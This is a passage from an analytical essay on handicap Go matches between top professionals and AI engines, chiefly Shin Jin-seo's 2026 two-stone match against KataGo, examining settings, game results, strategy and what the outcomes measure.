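The Game Arena's organisers use games for the reason Gelly and colleagues gave in 2012: a game produces a clear score and tests abilities that may matter elsewhere. This purpose fits neither side of the supposed shift in research aims. Nobody is trying to beat a human champion at chess, and a player who wants to understand a position would do better with Stockfish.

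### Lee Sedol and HanDol

Researchers no longer learned anything from programs beating people at Go on even terms, and contests became handicap matches, which measure how large a head start a person needs.

Lee Sedol played a three-game handicap match as his farewell in December 2019, a month after retiring. His opponent was HanDol, a program made by the South Korean company NHN. Around the start of that year, HanDol had beaten five leading Korean professionals, including Shin Jin-seo, in even games. The handicap depended on the results. Lee began with two stones, though HanDol still received the usual 7.5 points of komi, and if he won, the next game would be even.

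| Date | Handicap | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December | Two stones | Lee | 92 |
| 19 December | None | HanDol | 122 |
| 21 December | Two stones | HanDol | 181 |

Lee's decisive move in the first game was move 78, the same number as his wedge against AlphaGo. HanDol had failed to account for a way to capture three important stones. Lee said that any professional would have seen the move, so his win owed more to the program's error than to an exceptional idea. He lost the other two games, one of them with a two-stone handicap, which suggests that he needed a larger handicap, but three short games are weak evidence of how large.

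### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Professionals had also been playing handicap games against engines online for years. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the 2026 match, says FineArt, a Chinese engine, gives professionals two stones in casual games and wins about 90 percent of them, or slightly fewer against the best players. These games are popular with spectators, but the players have only a minute per move and little at stake.

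Shin, a top player, had time and a reason to try in his July 2026 match against KataGo. According to Morse, wealthy Korean fans of Shin paid for the match. Before it took place, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) listed the prize as 300 million won and a car. Afterwards, the Hong Kong report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026) said that Shin received 250 million won (about $170,000), including his playing fee, and the car.

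Shin took Black with two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi, which only prevents a draw. He had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin thought, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). AlphaGo had calculated during Lee's thinking time as well as its own.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves | Points lost from a lead of 18.5 |
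|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | All of them |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 or 299 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

The number of moves in the second game is uncertain. The Korean reports *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) and *신진서, AI 카타고에 2점 접바둑 승리, 기신전 승부 원점...카타고 첫 패* (한, 2026) give 290, while 羊城晚报 gives 299. The higher count may include neutral points that the players filled at the end, which would not affect the margin.

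The accounts of overtime are easier to reconcile. 羊城晚报 says that Shin had 30 seconds a move after his five hours, and 信報 says that he had one 30-second period. Under byo-yomi rules, both descriptions probably mean the same thing. Shin cannot have reached overtime in the second game, which lasted 4 hours 50 minutes including KataGo's moves.

The handicap stayed at two stones throughout the match, although 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026), a Korean report of the first game, describes it as changing with the results, as it had in Lee's match against HanDol.

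In game one, KataGo approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance at move 3. By Morse's account, Shin took this as a sign that the engine would play tricks instead of its best moves, and he became too cautious. Later he overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost it. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he resigned after move 245.

Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought even one win would be difficult. In the second game, he opened with a long corner sequence he knew well and kept his lead into the middle game. KataGo then attacked, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was going to lose. He found the right reply, played an accurate endgame and finished 4.5 points ahead.

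KataGo opened game three differently, and Shin answered with a solid move in the opposite corner. Both sides took territory without a large fight. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes Shin's win to avoiding battles. The game lasted well under four hours.

### Shrinking the board

The second game opened with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence that KataGo had needed special training to play. Shin wanted to settle a large part of the board early, so that KataGo would have less room to catch up.

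A player who starts with a large lead wins if the game ends before the lead is gone. Suppose Shin starts 18.5 points ahead of KataGo and loses 0.15 points on each move he has to work out for himself. In a game of 290 moves he makes 145, so he would lose about 21.8 points and the game by about 3. If he can play 25 of those moves from memory without losing anything, he loses 18 points on the other 120 and wins by half a point. The rates are invented, but they show why a long sequence that is even for both sides favours the player who starts ahead.

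The plan was risky because the sequence has many branches. Morse notes that professionals still trick each other in it after years of study. But Shin had studied the answers with KataGo, the same program he was playing against.

Morse also explains that KataGo followed the sequence because it has no information about its opponent or what that person has memorised, so it treats a hard sequence as hard for anyone. This is only part of the explanation, because in its normal mode KataGo also assumes an opponent about as strong as itself and chooses the sequence if the result looks fair. It does not look for positions where a person is likely to go wrong or avoid those a person is likely to know.

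KataGo has a setting for handicap games. Some of its training games pit a side with a long search against a side with a short one, and the network learns what works for each. When KataGo is set to play as the side with the longer search, it plays more aggressively, because the weaker side may not find the refutation. Morse thought this setting was on because of the strange move in game one. He later said that the organisers had turned down some of the handicap features, and he thinks this helps to explain the margin in game three.

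After the match, Shin said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). His description fits the third game better than the opening of the second.

### What the match measured

A two-stone handicap is a large advantage, with estimates of Black's lead ranging from about 17 to 18.5 points. Black gets one free move, worth about 12 points on an empty board, and gives White almost no komi, which is worth roughly another 6. According to 信報, KataGo estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99 percent at the start of the third game.

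That figure assumes that an engine plays both sides, so FineArt's record is a better guide to Shin's chances, and by that standard he did remarkably well. If his chance of winning each game had been 10 percent, he would have won at least two of three only about 3 percent of the time. Probably Shin was stronger than the professionals who play FineArt online, five hours of thinking time helped him, and KataGo was weaker under these conditions, but we can't tell from the match how much each factor contributed. With only three games, his true chance of winning with a two-stone handicap could be anywhere between about 9 and 99 percent.

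Morse doubts that Shin is only 7 points weaker than KataGo, even though game three might suggest it. If the gap were that small, Shin could have kept the game close without handicap stones by playing Black and giving no komi. Morse's doubt is reasonable because a player with an 18-point lead can choose simple positions and give up a few points for safety, while the engine, being behind, has to take risks that often lose more points. Shin would not have such a lead in an even game.

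Morse also thinks that Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions. Shin could see two lines of play to the end and still not know which left him 9 points ahead and which left him 7 points ahead. This is one teacher's opinion, but it fits how KataGo works, since its search depends on a network that evaluates whole-board positions.

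Some headlines left out the handicap. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) said in its headline that Shin was the first human to beat KataGo, and mentioned the two stones only in the summary below. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published in September, also omits the handicap. A reader who sees only the headline will think that people have caught up with engines, but the organisers gave Shin stones because he could not compete on even terms.

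The claim that Shin was first is also doubtful. Professionals had already beaten FineArt with a two-stone handicap, Lee had beaten HanDol with the same handicap, and Kellin Pelrine had beaten KataGo without a handicap by attacking its circular groups. 천 describes the achievement more carefully, calling Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, although with a two-stone handicap.

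Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the page for a course on the three games, says the match was meant to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help. Morse says the organisers chose KataGo partly because anyone can download it. Morse also attributes KataGo's strength partly to players who donated computing power to its training because they found its score estimates useful.

The sponsors plan to hold a match every year. Morse expects KataGo to give two stones again in 2027, but to calculate during Shin's turns and use its handicap setting. Shin has said he would like to play on terms less favourable to himself. If the engine's settings change each year, the results will not show whether people are catching up with it.
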